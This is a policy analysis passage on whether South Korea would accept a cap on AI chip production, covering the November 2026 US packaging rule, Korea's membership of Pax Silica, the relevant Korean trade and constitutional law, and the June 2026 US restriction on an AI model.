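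Washington's chip policy is causing it growing political trouble. James Jungbok Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that American policy risks burdening the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. China's state-run Global Times has urged Korean chipmakers to resist. By July 2026, American scrutiny had also spread beyond China. Chang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix in Washington's crosshairs over memory fabs*, described growing attention to the companies' expansion in Korea.

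### The November 2026 rule

The rule the Commerce Department announced on 16 November affects Korean companies that manufacture or package processors for other firms. They must presume that a processor made with fairly advanced methods is a controlled AI chip unless someone shows otherwise. If the US government has not approved the chip's designer, the manufacturer can rely on its own checks, or an approved packaging company can verify that the chip has fewer than about 30 billion transistors.

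The new rule closes both routes to designers based in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or owned by companies based there. It also closes them to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The purpose is to stop Chinese companies from ordering AI chips through shell companies, for instance by dividing a large design into smaller chips. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung, and ETNews reported fears that they will lose business. They may fill any freed capacity with orders from anyone else.

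### Pax Silica

Korea chose to join Pax Silica, a group the United States created to secure the supply of AI hardware and the minerals and energy it requires, and to reduce dependence on China. Korea, Japan, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore signed its founding declaration with the United States on 12 December 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US, Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration* (2025). The Netherlands attended but didn't sign. By August 2026 the group had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

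The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page of beliefs and intentions, written with verbs such as "recognize", "encourage" and "seek". Members recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies on sensitive technology, which leaves each country to decide those policies. The declaration sets no production limits and does not require members to adopt American export controls. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, mentions critics who call the initiative non-binding and unfocused, though he thinks well of its potential.

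In one sentence of the declaration, members say they believe they should coordinate to protect private investment from "overcapacity and unfair dumping practices". Many people read this as a criticism of China, according to Digital Watch's *Nations unite to strengthen AI and chip networks*. Korean memory makers would welcome less production by their Chinese competitors. The declaration's sentence is a commercial complaint about other countries' output and doesn't imply that Korea is willing to restrain its own.

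Seoul wanted investment, research and exchanges of skilled workers from Pax Silica. At the group's second summit, in June 2026, Vice Foreign Minister Kim Jina presented Korea's strategy for supporting its chip industry and asked for a "stable and predictable business environment", according to IANS's *S. Korean Vice FM attends Pax Silica Summit*. The summit's separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* favours "pro-growth" regulation, more data centres and wider access to computing power. Membership of this group is therefore poor evidence of openness to a cap.

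### Losing a customer and losing output

A manufacturer barred from selling to one group of buyers may still be able to sell the same chips to others, while a production cap leaves it with fewer chips to sell. Suppose a company makes 100 stacks of HBM and sells 20 of them to China. If it loses that market but sells the 20 stacks elsewhere at a 10% discount, its revenue falls by 2%. If a government instead forbids it to make those 20 stacks, and the price stays the same, its revenue falls by 20%. A cap on every producer might raise the price enough to offset that loss, but only if competitors obeyed it.

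How much the two policies differ in practice depends on demand. In early 2025, Samsung may not have been able to sell American buyers the older memory it had been selling to China. By late 2026, HBM was so scarce that a supplier would have had little trouble replacing a customer.

Export controls also let a country keep investing. Its factories run at full capacity, builders and equipment suppliers keep their orders, and a later government can reopen the market. The controls further appeal to Korea because they hold back Chinese competitors. An output cap would apply to Korean factories first and weaken Chinese ones only if China agreed to it.

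### What Korean law would allow

Korean law gives the government considerable power over exports and some temporary power over production. Under the Foreign Trade Act, companies need permission to export strategic goods. The trade minister may also restrict exports of designated goods to carry out a treaty, and may limit their quantity and destination. The Industrial Technology Protection Act covers transfers of important know-how abroad, including methods for making memory chips, but does not limit sales of the chips themselves.

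An export quota under the Foreign Trade Act is probably the closest thing to a chip cap in existing law. Most Korean HBM goes abroad for packaging, so a strict quota would soon force the factories to slow down. It would still not limit production itself, because a company could build up stocks or sell to a packaging plant in Korea. Nor would it give foreign inspectors a right to enter a factory. World Trade Organization rules also generally forbid export quotas, with an exception for essential security interests.

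The Price Stabilization Act lets the government give manufacturers instructions about output, deliveries and exports, for up to five months at a time, when prices are rising sharply and goods are short. The government used this power for face masks in 2020 and for urea solution, which diesel vehicles need, in 2021, both times to get more of a scarce product to Korean users. The act would be a poor basis for a standing cap on chips, because it is meant to relieve shortages and each order lasts at most five months.

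Article 126 of the constitution is another obstacle. It forbids the state to control the management of private companies unless a law provides for it to meet an urgent need of national defence or the economy. Samsung and SK Hynix also could not simply agree to cap their output, because competition law treats such an agreement as a cartel unless a law or the competition authority permits it.

A standing cap would therefore almost certainly need a new statute or a treaty. A ratified treaty has the same force as domestic law in Korea, and one that imposed a burden of this size would need the National Assembly's consent. Either way, the Assembly would have to vote for the cap, so a president could not adopt one quietly.

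### When Washington restricted a model

Korea experienced another country's export control as a customer in June 2026, when the United States restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5. The interruption was temporary, but Ha Jung-woo cited it as an example on 31 August when he called for Korea to keep building its own models. Nam quotes him as warning that unequal access to the best models "could cause gaps in national capabilities".

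Ha may have believed this already, because he used to run an AI research centre at Naver, which builds such models. The reasoning is still sound. A country that loses access to something important will try to make its own, much as China has done in response to American chip controls. Each such control gives the countries it affects a reason to want more computing power at home, which makes a common limit on chips harder to negotiate.

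After the June 2026 episode, Korea would also want a treaty to guarantee it access to models or computing power, on terms that Washington could not suspend on its own. A chip cap would leave existing accelerators with their owners, who are mostly American.

### A follower, or a guardian of its own capacity?

Korea's consistent record is evidence that it will follow Washington. The companies obeyed the HBM rule at some cost, applied for licences for their own factories and coordinated their upgrades with American officials. Conservative and liberal governments both took this approach, and Lee Jae Myung's government signed the Pax Silica declaration within its first seven months.

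But much of that record shows American power more than Korean agreement. Korea's chipmakers could not have defied the HBM rule without risking their supply of tools. Seoul could have adopted matching controls on equipment, as Japan and the Netherlands did, but it had not done so by the end of 2024. Chanlett-Avery and Lee (2026) describe Lee Jae Myung's government as keeping the alliance steady while trying to reduce overdependence on the United States.

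There is also real evidence that Korea guards its capacity, but it comes partly from companies. SK Hynix's campaign to fill the Dalian cleanroom is what one would expect of any business with unused space and eager customers. Ha's conclusion about Mythos 5 is better evidence of official thinking, but it concerns AI models rather than chips.

The two readings are more compatible than they seem. Korea lets Washington influence who buys its chips but protects its own ability to make them. It has not had to choose between the alliance and its total output, because Washington has wanted its allies to make more chips.

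Korea's compliance under this much pressure should hardly change the estimate of its willingness to accept a cap. In the invented example, 55 willing governments and 410 unwilling ones remained after the autumn's statements on slowing AI. If 98% of the willing governments and 95% of the unwilling ones would have obeyed the HBM rule, about 54 and 390 remain, so the chance that Korea is willing stays at about 12%.

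The record is a better guide to what would happen if Washington changed its mind and wanted a worldwide cap. The United States already decides which machines Korean companies may install in China, and their factories in Korea also depend on American tools. Washington could therefore put great pressure on Seoul to join a cap, whatever Seoul thought of the idea. That would be a far harsher use of American power than anything so far, against an ally whose memory chips American companies badly need. President Trump's government has shown no interest in trying.
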